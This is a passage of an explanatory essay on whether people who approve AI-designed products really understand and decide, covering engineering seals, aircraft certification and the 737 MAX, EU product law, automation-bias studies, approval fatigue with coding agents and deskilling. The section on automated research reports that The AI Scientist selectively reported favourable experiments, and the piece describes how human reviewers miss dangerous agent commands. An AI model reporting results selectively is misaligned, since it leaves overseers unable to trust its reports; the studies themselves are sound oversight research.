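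The hard cases will probably concern what the Qualified Person reads. A batch record can run to hundreds of pages, and a language model could summarize it in two. If the summary left out the warm tank, the Qualified Person would certify the batch without knowing there was anything to judge, but would still be responsible for it. The draft allowed language models in non-critical work as long as qualified staff made sure the output was suitable. It is debatable whether such a summary is non-critical.

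### Approving an aircraft

Before a company can sell a new type of airliner, an aviation authority has to certify the design. This involves thousands of findings, each that a part of the aircraft meets a particular rule. The US authority, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), has never had enough engineers to make them all, so US law lets it delegate the work. It can authorise individual engineers, or a manufacturer to run a unit of its own employees who make findings on the FAA's behalf. Boeing has had such a unit since 2009.

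The manufacturer proposes a certification plan that lists the applicable rules. For each rule, the plan says whether the manufacturer will show compliance by analysis, simulation or test. The FAA decides which findings it will make itself. Company engineers produce the evidence, and a delegated engineer reviews it and signs a statement that the design complies. The FAA then issues the certificate, based largely on those statements.

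A delegated engineer needs expertise in the field of the finding and has to understand the evidence for it, but doesn't need to understand the rest of the aircraft. Engineers who sign carelessly can lose their authorisation. The main objection to the system is that the company that wants the approval also pays the engineer's salary. Its defenders answer that the people who know a design best usually work for the firm that made it. In Europe, approved design organisations similarly employ engineers to check the evidence independently of the colleagues who produced it.

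EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, has sorted AI systems into three levels by how they share work with people. In the 2024 version of its guidance, a level 1 system assists a person, for example by suggesting a route. A level 2 system works in a team with a person and can do some tasks itself. A level 3 system makes decisions and acts, and in its most advanced form nobody can override it. The detailed guidance covered only the first two levels.

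The levels describe the relationship between an AI system and its user, such as a pilot or an air traffic controller, so they are of little help with an AI system that designed a wing rib and has no part in flying the aircraft. An older rule in DO-178C, the aviation software standard, is more useful here. Developers must qualify a tool, which means showing that people can depend on it, if it replaces a required step and nobody verifies its output in the usual way. A company can therefore let an unqualified AI system write flight software, as long as the software then goes through every check the standard requires, including the reviews that depend on somebody understanding the code.

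### The 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX had all the approvals it needed. Its engines were larger and sat further forward than those of earlier 737s, which changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down by moving the horizontal tail. In the original design, MCAS acted only in unusual high-speed manoeuvres and moved the tail by up to 0.6 degrees. In 2016, after flight tests, Boeing extended it to low speeds and let it move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees at a time. MCAS relied on one sensor and could activate repeatedly.

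The safety analysis that Boeing first gave the FAA described the smaller movement. The FAA specialists in charge of pilot training did not learn of the change. They believed MCAS would hardly ever activate, so they agreed that the pilots' manual did not need to mention it. An international panel of aviation authorities concluded in October 2019 that the FAA had been at least partly aware of MCAS, but had received the information in fragments, spread across groups that had little contact.

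Boeing also assumed that pilots would recognise a mistaken activation and correct it within about four seconds. In a 2012 simulator test, one of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds and called the outcome catastrophic. Investigators for the US House of Representatives reported in 2020 that some of the Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew of this result, but found no evidence that anyone had told the agency.

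In October 2018 and March 2019, wrong sensor readings triggered MCAS on two flights, one in Indonesia and one in Ethiopia. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. In January 2021, Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion under a deal that deferred its prosecution for deceiving the FAA. A jury later acquitted the only employee prosecutors charged.

MCAS was simple, though the case is sometimes used as a warning about technology too complex to understand. An engineer could have explained the system and its reliance on one sensor in a few minutes. The people who gave approval lacked facts that others had, and each signature covered part of the design as it stood when someone assessed it.

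An AI agent could open the same gap much faster, because it can revise a design hundreds of times after an engineer has assessed it. Part of the remedy is to tie each signature to an exact version, as Langley's drawing rules do. Design software could cancel an approval whenever the file changes. But someone would still have to recognise that going from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees makes a minor system dangerous. If the software cancelled approvals hundreds of times a week, engineers might renew them without checking what changed.

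In December 2020 the US Congress barred the FAA from delegating the finding of compliance for a critical system on an airliner until the agency has itself reviewed and validated the manufacturer's assumptions about how people will behave. The FAA must therefore understand this one part of the evidence, the part that had failed, instead of relying on a delegate's statement as it could before.

### Sending a chip to the factory

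No law requires a particular person to approve the tape-out of an ordinary chip, but chip companies check layouts very thoroughly because of their contracts with the factory and the cost of a mistake.

The design team runs sign-off checks. One compares every shape in the layout with the factory's rules on minimum widths and spacings. Another confirms that the layout contains the same circuit as the approved design. Others test whether signals arrive in time and whether every part of the chip gets enough power. The team fixes each violation or asks the factory for a waiver. The engineers responsible for each area approve their own results, and a senior manager, who cannot have examined the chip's billions of transistors, approves the release. The factory then makes the masks, the patterned plates it uses to print each layer. An error found after that can require a new set of masks and delay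 the chip by months.

The factory typically promises that the chips will match the layout and that its process will perform within stated limits, but not that the circuit will do what the customer wanted. The customer bears that risk, so when it signs, it is mostly protecting itself. The people who sign have no licence that could be revoked, though they may well lose their jobs over a mistake.

A company may therefore decide how much its people must understand. OpenAI could put machine-improved circuits into its Jalapeño chip without asking any authority. A firm could also send an agent's entire layout to the factory because it had passed the automatic checks, and accept the loss if it failed. Tobias Pohl, whose company CELUS sells AI software for electronics, argues in Electronic Design's *AI as a Copilot Keeps Engineers in Control of Electronics Design* (2026) that firms should keep the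 engineer as the principal decision-maker when they automate, but in chip design companies are free to ignore this advice.

The law applies later, to the product that contains the chip. A carmaker that buys a chip for its brakes has to show that the car is safe, so it will usually ask the supplier for evidence about the chip's design.

### Goods that the maker approves itself

For most ordinary goods sold in the EU, no outsider approves the design beforehand. The manufacturer assesses the risks, tests the product or has a laboratory test it, and puts the evidence in a technical file. Someone then signs a declaration of conformity for the company. Under the EU's law on the security of digital products, quoted in Springlex's *Annex VIII Conformity assessment procedures*, the manufacturer declares compliance "on its sole responsibility". The signer needs authority from the company but doesn't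 need a degree or licence.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain when this is enough. EU law has a set of assessment procedures labelled A to H. Under procedure A, the manufacturer does everything itself. The Commission intends this procedure for simple products that pose little risk, according to its general guide to product rules. The other procedures, in one combination or another, involve a notified body, an independent organisation that a national government has designated to assess products. The body may examine the design, the production or both.

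Each product law specifies which procedures a manufacturer may use. A toy maker may use procedure A only if it follows official standards that cover all the relevant safety requirements. A maker of radio equipment may do its own safety assessment even without using such standards. If OpenAI's talking device contained a radio and went on sale in Europe, OpenAI could itself declare the device safe, even though the model's design did not account for some of the factory's limits.

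None of these procedures requires a company to state who or what designed the product. Market surveillance authorities can demand the file once a product is on sale and have unsafe products withdrawn. A company whose AI system wrote both the design and the risk assessment might produce an excellent file that none of its staff could defend in conversation.

### Whether EU law reaches an AI system that designs

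Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, on human oversight, applies only to AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Developers must build these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use (INNOQ, *Article 14*). The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do and notice when it behaves abnormally (European Commission, *Article 14*). They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other available evidence should have led them to reject it.

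These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

An AI system in the second group is high-risk if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and that product needs an outside assessment. A camera system that stops a robot when a person walks into its cell is a safety component. The European Commission's *High-risk AI in regulated products* explains that software that recommends music in a toy is not one.

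A program that designs a lift's brake seems to fall outside the definition of a safety component. The Commission's draft guidelines treat a safety component as something that is, or is meant to be, part of the product, and the design program stays in the engineer's office. The July amendments probably don't change this. They state that an AI system qualifies if its failure would endanger health and safety, and a program that miscalculates a brake could do that, but the amended definition still begins with "a component of a product or of an AI system". The guidelines, however, are only a draft and predate the amendments.

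The July regulation removed most of the AI Act's direct requirements for machinery and required the Commission to add equivalent ones to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. The Machinery Regulation takes effect on 20 January 2027, as EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) notes. It requires an outside assessment for six categories of product, according to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*. One of these is safety components that use machine learning and whose behaviour can change by itself. Again, the rule concerns AI inside the machine. A company that uses AI to design a lathe must show that the lathe is safe, just as it would if a person had designed it.

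An article in Social Europe objects that the change temporarily leaves machinery makers without AI-specific rules for safety functions. EUROGIP, a French body that deals with workplace risks, says in effect that the general health and safety requirements still apply in full. Both points are correct. In the meantime, a maker must not sell a dangerous machine, but Article 14 does not set out what the operator must be able to understand or override.

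Aircraft also remain under their own regulatory system. When the Commission writes aviation rules on AI safety components, it must take the AI Act's high-risk requirements into account. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* describes how the July regulation extended that duty to more of the Commission's rule-making powers.

The new Product Liability Directive comes closest to addressing the use of AI in design. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) brought its start date forward by one day, so it covers products that go on the market after 8 December 2026. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless. If a defective bicycle pedal snaps and injures someone, the manufacturer is therefore liable no matter who or what designed it. The European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024) still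 allows claims for breach of contract or carelessness under national law.

The directive also widens the meaning of "product" to include software, and treats the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer, according to the text published by Lexaris. Digital manufacturing files count as well, IBF Solutions explains, so a firm that sells a file for 3D-printing the pedal could be liable for a flaw in it. It is less certain whether the supplier of the AI system that drew the pedal would also have to pay. Information is not a product, and the injured cyclist might have to prove a defect in the AI system as well as in the pedal.

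A design that nobody understands would tend to put the manufacturer in a worse legal position. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) explains that a court may presume a defect if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. In most countries, a manufacturer can escape liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. This defence would fail if a known test would have exposed the defect, even if the manufacturer's own engineers did not understand the design. By late summer 2026, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had fully written the directive into national law, so many details will differ between countries or arrive late.

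| EU rule | Date | AI inside a product | AI that only designs a product |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | 2 August 2028 for regulated products | Covered if high-risk; separate rules for machinery and aircraft | Probably not covered |
| Machinery Regulation | 20 January 2027; AI requirements by 2 August 2028 | Covered if it affects safety | Covered only in that the finished machine must be safe |
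| Product Liability Directive | Products marketed after 8 December 2026 | Covered | Maker liable for the finished product; AI supplier possibly liable |

### Where the signer has to understand

Some of these approvals require the signer to understand the work, while others require only a good set of records.

| Approval | What the signer must personally understand | What the signer may take from records |
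|---|---|---|
| Engineer's seal | The engineering decisions in the whole of the sealed work | Drafting and calculations done under their direction |
| Medicine batch | The process, its deviations and whether the quality system is reliable | Test results and production steps |
| Aircraft finding | Why the evidence shows that this part meets this rule | The rest of the aircraft |
| Chip tape-out | Nothing by law; whatever the company requires | All the sign-off checks |
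| Self-declared goods | Nothing by law | The technical file |

Signature requirements depend more on who relies on the signature than on how dangerous the product is. The law requires more of the person who approves a car park than of the person who approves a chip, even though the chip may end up in millions of devices. A building official, a pharmacist or a passenger can do little to check the work, so the state requires a competent person to check it for them. A chip company that approves its own layout bears most of the loss if the layout is bad.

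Designs that nobody can explain will therefore meet resistance in some places and almost none in others. A licensed engineer in North Carolina could not properly seal the plans for a roof whose shape they could not explain, even if the design had passed every simulation. One of Sengupta's random-looking radio chips could be manufactured and put into a phone based on measurements alone. The company would be liable if the phone injured somebody, but it would have broken no rule about who may sign.

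## Whether the person who signs really decides

Licensing boards and regulators specify what a signer must know, but they rarely see how the signer reached a decision. An engineer's seal on a set of drawings looks the same whether the engineer spent a week asking questions about them or sealed them after half a minute.

To tell a decision from a formality, it helps to ask what would have happened if the design had been bad. If the engineer would have refused it, the signature was a decision. If the engineer would have signed anyway, it was a formality, even if the design happened to be sound. Researchers can test this by giving reviewers work with known faults and counting the share they stop, which is their catch rate. (A reviewer who refuses everything has a perfect catch rate, so the good designs they turn away have to count too.)

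### What a signer needs in order to refuse

Suppose an AI agent delivers a new bracket at four on a Friday, and the workshop wants an engineer's approval by five. An hour is enough time to read the stress results but perhaps not to rerun them. To really decide, the engineer also needs information, such as the loads the agent assumed and the versions that failed, and enough competence to notice that those loads leave out vibration. The engineer needs the authority to refuse too, which has little effect if a manager can take the drawing to a colleague who will sign it. Finally, the engineer has to face some consequence for approving a bad bracket.

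Sterz and colleagues call the combination of time, information and competence epistemic access, and authority is a form of what they call causal power. Penalties for wrong approvals are the usual way to give people the right intentions. In practice, the consequences tend to encourage approval. Everyone notices the delay when an engineer refuses a drawing, but a bad bracket may crack years later, when the engineer has changed jobs.

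Even a little extra work can discourage people from objecting. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants labelled data using AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took more effort.

### Doctors who see a wrong suggestion

The best evidence on competence comes from medicine, where researchers can show doctors cases with known answers. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a 2023 study in which the radiologist Thomas Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms to grade on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast images. The radiologists saw a suggested grade beside each image and believed it came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to make the product look credible, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

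The inexperienced radiologists graded about 80 percent of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 20 percent when it was wrong. The very experienced radiologists fell from 82 to 46 percent, so experience reduced the harm from wrong suggestions a good deal but did not eliminate it.

These figures probably overstate what happens in a clinic. A product that was wrong 12 times in 40 would not stay in use for long, and in the study no patient was waiting for the result. The 80 percent also does not measure how well the radiologists read unaided, because the correct suggestions may have helped them.

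A smaller study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, did compare readings with and without AI. Nine readers examined 20 brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in a blood vessel. On scans where the AI had raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers reported no aneurysm in 63 percent of readings without the AI's marks, but in only 23 percent with them. For very experienced readers, the figure was 63 percent in both cases. Each group contributed only 30 such readings, so the apparent lack of effect on very experienced readers might not hold up in a larger study.

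A trial with a much more accurate system had different results. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports 5,264 diagnoses that pathologists made with AI help. The AI was wrong in 120 of them, and in 93 of those the pathologist's final diagnosis matched its mistake. Most of these matches are not clear evidence of blind acceptance, because in 81 of them the pathologist had also been wrong without the AI. In the other 12, the pathologist had been right without it. Another 477 diagnoses went from wrong to right with the AI's help.

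Still, those 12 cases are a large share of the ones in which the pathologist could have caught the AI's mistake. The figures imply that pathologists had been right on their own in at most 39 of the 120 cases. So when they were right and the AI was wrong, they deferred to it at least three times in ten. The AI did little harm overall mainly because it was seldom wrong, and less because pathologists could overrule it.

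In another pathology experiment, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), automation bias was rarer, at about 7 percent. The pathologists made an initial assessment before consulting the AI, and they were reluctant to change it whether or not the AI was right. Forming a view first may therefore protect people from bad advice but also lead them to ignore some good advice. Time pressure did not make the errors more frequent, though it seemed to make them more serious.

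Laws that ask overseers to stay aware of automation bias may not be enough to prevent it. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* cites a chest X-ray study in which clinicians, including experts, followed wrong AI advice even after being told that the system was unreliable. People also follow bad advice from other people. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which inaccurate advice made doctors less accurate whether it was labelled as coming from an AI or a human.

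### Engineers choosing between brackets

Engineers do not always defer to AI. *Adopting "blackbox" engineering advice* (Nandy, Herrera and Goucher-Lambert, 2025) reports two experiments in which 90 participants saw pairs of brackets from GE's contest and chose the better design in each pair. They weighed strength against weight and, in the second experiment, manufacturing time. Participants could rotate each bracket on screen, see how it bent under load, and compare the figures on graphs. They also saw a suggestion from what they believed was an optimisation model. The suggestion was sometimes the better design, sometimes the worse one, and sometimes an arbitrary choice between two designs of about equal merit.

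The participants followed the suggestions too little, often overruling the model and choosing a worse bracket when it could objectively identify the better one. They followed arbitrary suggestions too often, but only when they had two goals to weigh. In some trials Nandy and colleagues explained the suggestion by showing a similar bracket that the model would also have recommended. The researchers found no evidence that this changed participants' choices.

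One likely reason for the difference from the radiologists is that the evidence was on the screen. Anyone can compare two bars on a graph, but it takes years to learn to read a mammogram. If so, engineers will defer more when the evidence is harder to read, as it is when an agent delivers a whole processor.

Working with AI can also make people misjudge their own competence. Carnegie Mellon University's *Human & AI Hybrid Teams*, which summarises experiments on design and decision-making, reports that people often blamed themselves when the AI performed poorly. They then trusted their own judgment less and kept relying on bad advice. In tests with truss bridges, teams with AI help started ahead of teams without it but later did no better, and sometimes worse.

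### Ninety-seven approvals in a hundred

Programmers who work with AI agents give approval far more often than most engineers do. An agent may stop dozens of times in a session to ask whether it can run a command or change a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of these requests.

That figure alone proves little, because most of the requests are probably harmless. Anthropic therefore also measured how often people catch dangerous ones. A research firm hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one ordinary request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. Testers stopped about 17 percent of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5 percent of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

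Anthropic published the study to justify replacing most of these requests with an automatic check, which blocked 89 percent of the same commands. The company has an interest in that comparison. The testers were also working on somebody else's project, so a mistake would have had no consequences for them. But they knew someone was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful than usual.

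The automatic check in the study missed 116 of the 1,053 commands, and the testers caught six of those. These figures suggest that if a company had used both, human approval would have raised the catch rate from 89 percent to just under 90.

Users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code presents for whole tasks. Plans come up less often than commands, and users can compare them with what they wanted. This suggests that the same person may really decide at one point in the work and just click to approve at another.

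*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar split in a survey of 203 developers. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of their agents' code, 61 percent still often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems did this more often than those who didn't, possibly because heavy users hear of more problems and face more approval requests.

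Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115. How closely they checked an agent's actions depended on their trust in the agent, the importance of the task, the time they had and the consequences of the action. Salerno and colleagues advise agent developers not to treat repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because the user may simply be tired. They also want users to be able to reject an agent's whole approach as well as a single step, which would give a refusal more effect.

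### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025 the technology chief of a medium-sized software company told its engineers to double their output within a year by using AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026 and counted pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a colleague normally reviews before they go into the product.

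The company met its target after ten months. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21 to 44 a month, and AI wrote about 90 percent of them by the end. The number of developers also grew, so total pull requests rose to 3.1 times their earlier level. The number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each had about twice as many changes to review.

| Review of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
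|---|---|---|
| At least one person reviewed it | 89% | 68% |
| A person reviewed it and wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| A person approved it without comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| An automated reviewer checked it | About 19% | About 84% |

The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three changes a month, while silent approvals roughly doubled. Because the volume of changes tripled, the company as a whole probably had more commented reviews than before. But the number of changes that no person looked at rose about ninefold, if the percentages and the volume are measured from the same starting point.

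Quality did not obviously suffer. Developers did not reverse a larger share of changes than before, and they did not seem to make extra bug fixes after AI-written changes. The automated reviewers may have done the job well, or the human reviews may never have caught many faults. Any damage may also not have appeared yet, since He and colleagues note that these measures miss some defects, outages and code that becomes hard to maintain.

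### How better designs can let more faults through

Göpfert and colleagues expect people to check less carefully as AI-made designs improve, which would make each remaining error more likely to be missed. The number of faulty designs that are approved equals the total number of designs, times the share that are faulty, times the share of those that reviewers miss.

Suppose human designers send a reviewer 100 designs, of which 10 percent are faulty. The reviewer has time to study each one and catches 90 percent of the faulty designs, so 1 of the 10 gets through. Then an AI system takes over and sends 1,000 designs in the same period, of which 2 percent are faulty. The reviewer now has a tenth of the time for each design and catches 60 percent of the faulty ones, so 8 of the 20 get through.

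The AI system is five times as reliable as the human team, yet eight times as many faulty designs reach the workshop. To let only one faulty design through, the reviewer would have to catch 95 percent of the faults in a tenth of the time. Anyone who buys one of these products is still slightly safer than before, because the share of faulty designs among those approved falls from about 1.1 to 0.8 percent. The overall effect on safety therefore depends on whether the harm comes from each product separately or from the total number of faulty ones, as it would if a single failure could bring down a power grid.

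The figures are invented, but the fall in the catch rate is realistic even if the reviewer has plenty of time. In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to search cluttered pictures for a tool. The volunteers missed 7 percent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30 percent when only 1 in 100 did. People who seldom find anything decide sooner that nothing is there.

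### Looking beyond the finished product

Even a reviewer with enough time can't find a fault that has left no trace in the material. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) studied this problem in two systems that run machine-learning research from idea to paper, including an earlier version of The AI Scientist.

A common fault in such research is to run many experiments and report only the one that scored best on the final test. Luo and colleagues gave The AI Scientist sets of five candidate experiments and rigged the scores so that the candidates with the worst results in development had the best test results. The system then chose the candidate with the worst development results 49 percent of the time, and never did so when the scores agreed. A reader of the finished paper would see the one good result without knowing about the other four candidates.

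They then tested whether more material would help an auditor. For each of four kinds of fault, they assembled 200 research projects, half of them faulty. An auditor who saw only the paper judged 51 percent of the projects correctly, about the same as chance. An auditor who also saw the code and the logs of everything the system had done judged 74 percent correctly. The share of faulty projects caught rose from 47 to 78 percent, and the share of sound ones wrongly flagged fell from 44 to 30 percent.

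The auditor was a language model, and Luo and colleagues had planted some of the faults themselves. A person might do worse because the logs can be very long, or better by asking questions. But nobody can tell from a single reported result how many others the system threw away. An engineer who receives only the final drawing of a bracket, without the failed simulations before it, has the same problem.

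People can't read every log when a system produces papers faster than they can read them. The Fully Automated Research System (FARS) wrote more than 166 papers in its first roughly 417 hours, about one every two and a half hours. *AI Scientist Mission Control (AIMC)* (Pal and Mueller, August 2026) presents a tool for overseeing such a system and tries it on 103 FARS papers. The tool draws a map that places papers on similar topics close together. It also shows which weaknesses recur, such as poor comparisons with earlier methods, and how they change over time. A researcher can then pick out and read the papers that are unusually novel or doubtful.

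This is a sensible way to use scarce attention, but the quality scores come from an automated reviewer. If that reviewer overlooks a kind of fault, the tool will direct people away from the papers that have it. About three quarters of the papers scored between 5 and 6, so the scores also barely distinguish most of them. Pal and Mueller present a case study, which doesn't show whether people who use the tool catch more faults than people who pick papers at random.

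### Who takes the blame

When one of the eight faulty designs fails, it has an engineer's name on it. In 2019 the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that the nearest human in an automated system can absorb the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the reputation of the system and its makers.

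One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and the pilots, suddenly in charge and confused by their instruments, stalled the aircraft. Much of the public discussion was about the pilots' mistakes, but Elish drew attention to the automation, which had returned control to them just when the speed sensors had failed.

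It is fair to blame an engineer who had a week, all the logs and the power to refuse, but signed without looking. Elish's term applies when the signer is responsible but lacks the means to exercise that responsibility. In the invented example, one person has to review 1,000 designs in the time that 100 used to take, and whoever set that pace made most of the decision.

Ben Green, who studies algorithms and public policy at the University of Michigan, took the argument further in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms and concluded that people mostly can't provide the oversight the policies expect. He argued that the policies then do harm, because the promise of a human check makes it acceptable to use a flawed algorithm that officials might otherwise have rejected. A company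 could likewise adopt a design program despite its mistakes because an engineer signs everything.

A weak human check is better than none once the algorithm is in use, but Green's complaint is about the earlier choice to use it. He proposes that agencies first justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that people can oversee it as planned. The public should then have a chance to review those reasons.

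Anthropic drew a different conclusion from similar evidence. It found that people were poor at approving commands, and it handed most approvals to software. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves, although its own test gives little reason to expect them to review them well without better conditions.

### Making review work better

Green's evidence comes from people working under existing arrangements, which a company can change. Three common proposals are to review a sample carefully, rank designs by risk, and plant faults. The table applies the first two to the invented example, assuming that careful review always catches 90 percent of faults.

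| What the reviewer does | Faulty designs | Caught | Let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studies all of 100 designs | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| Skims all of 1,000 designs | 20 | 12 | 8 |
| Studies a random 100 of the 1,000 | 20 | About 2 | About 18 |
| Studies the riskiest 100, which include 16 of the faulty ones | 20 | About 14 | About 6 |

A random sample is a poor way to catch individual faults, but it gives an estimate of the whole batch's quality. If the reviewer studies 100 designs and finds two faults, the company can send all 1,000 back to be redone, as factories have long done with batches of parts. The estimate is rough, since two faults in 100 are consistent with a true rate from about 0.2 to 7 percent.

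Ranking by risk catches more faults than skimming only if the ranking is good. In this example, at least 14 of the 20 faulty designs must rank among the riskiest 100. Ranking designs by the harm a failure would do is easier than predicting which ones are faulty, because an engineer can usually tell that a failed flight control would do more harm than a failed cup holder. He and colleagues make a similar recommendation for software, that companies decide in advance which changes can go through without human review, set targets for the depth of review as well as for output, and keep track of the code that no person has read.

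Planted faults measure the catch rate directly, as in Anthropic's test, and may also raise it. In later experiments, Wolfe and colleagues found that volunteers missed fewer rare targets when they had short practice sessions with frequent targets and feedback on every mistake. Airports do something similar by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. There is much less evidence from engineers reviewing designs, and a missing load case is harder to plant convincingly than a picture of a knife. Someone also has to keep the planted designs from reaching the workshop.

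*Does More Advice Help?* (2024) reports three randomised experiments in which people made decisions with AI advice. When they always saw a second opinion as well, they followed bad AI advice less often but also rejected good advice more often. When they could choose whether to ask a peer, they sometimes followed less bad advice without rejecting more good advice.

An AI system can supply the second opinion, as long as it doesn't replace the first. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) had 45 scientists assess reviews of papers from the *Nature* family of journals. Of the points that only AI reviewers raised, 82 percent were correct. But AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper about 21 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent for human reviewers, so three AI reviewers provide much less variety than three people do.

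None of these methods gives a reviewer the authority to refuse, and a catch rate measured in a quiet week may not hold the day before a deadline. But a company that plants faults regularly, including in busy weeks, would have the kind of evidence Green asks for. If its engineers caught 13.6 percent of the planted faults, it could no longer present their signatures as a safeguard.

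## Whether people keep the skill to judge and to take over

A company that plants faults in its designs can measure how many its engineers catch this year. They or their successors may catch fewer in ten years, because people keep this skill by doing the work, and AI agents now do more of that work. Deskilling is the loss of an ability because a machine has taken over the work that maintained it.

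### The work that automation leaves to people

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described the problem in industrial plants and on flight decks. Engineers who regard the operator as slow and unreliable automate everything they can. The operator is left with the tasks they could not work out how to automate, and has to take over when something goes wrong, but no longer gets practice from the routine work that the machine now does.

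Experienced operators move a process to a new level with few adjustments and the output changes smoothly, while inexperienced operators make it swing back and forth around the target. An operator who has only watched the controls for years may have become inexperienced again, and can't easily tell whether the swings come from a fault in the plant or from their own corrections. They also have to take over just when the process is going wrong, so they need more skill than usual.

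Knowledge fades similarly, because people recall best what they use often. To take over, they also need to know what the process is doing at that moment. Bainbridge notes that operators of manual plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking control, to get a feel for the process. Operators don't have that time in an emergency. The pilots of Air France flight 447 had to take over immediately when their autopilot switched off.

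Designers are seldom in such a hurry, but they can face the same difficulty. If Design Conductor, the agent that designed a processor in 12 hours, could not solve a timing problem, the engineer who took over would have to solve it in an unfamiliar circuit.

In 1983, former manual operators still monitored many automated plants. Bainbridge warned that these plants were "riding on their skills", which later generations of operators would not have. An expert's skill can fade, a beginner may never acquire it, and eventually a whole field may be unable to work without the machine. The evidence for some of these losses is much stronger than for others.

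### Experts who stop practising

The best-known study concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after they introduced an AI system that marks suspicious spots on the screen. The share of examinations in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4 percent of 795 to 22.4 percent of 648. The 19 doctors had nearly 28 years of experience on average.

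The study was not randomised, so something else may have caused the drop. The later patients were slightly younger and more of them were men, although the drop remained after adjustment for age and sex. Workload is harder to rule out. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity for patients on their waiting lists. They did 1,382 examinations in the second period, with and without AI, compared with 795 in the first. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, and the study has no record of how long each examination took.

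*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) adds a weak objection, that the fall in the average number of adenomas found per examination was not statistically significant. The average fell by a fifth, from 0.54 to 0.43, and only narrowly missed significance. Doctors found about as many advanced adenomas as before, which is more reassuring.

Even if the AI caused the drop, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Budzyń and colleagues argue that such experienced doctors were unlikely to change much in three months. They use this point to dismiss other trends over time as an explanation, but it also makes fading skill less likely. They suspect that the doctors became less motivated and less focused when the AI was off.

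An experiment with reading problems makes that explanation more plausible. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), people who lost AI help partway through solved 76 percent of the last three problems, while people who never had help solved 89 percent. The group that lost help also skipped more problems. People don't forget how to read in one sitting, so at least part of the difference probably came from reduced effort.

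*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura and colleagues, 2025) found no decline among doctors at a Japanese hospital in the three years after it installed AI in half of its examination rooms. In the rooms without AI, doctors who had been good at finding adenomas kept improving, and the others stayed about the same. This study was not randomised either. In both countries the doctors still did about half of their examinations without AI, so neither study shows what happens to people who always work with AI.

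Some skills may also last longer than others. In 2014 the NASA psychologist Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with less automation than usual. The pilots could still handle the aircraft fairly well, although they said they seldom practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising when instruments had failed. If engineers are similar, they may still be able to draw a bracket long after they have stopped noticing when a load has been left out of the design.

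### Beginners who never learn

Experiments are easier with beginners, because a researcher can teach something new and test it the same day. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers two small tasks with Trio, a library of ready-made code that none of them had used. A randomly chosen half had access to an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

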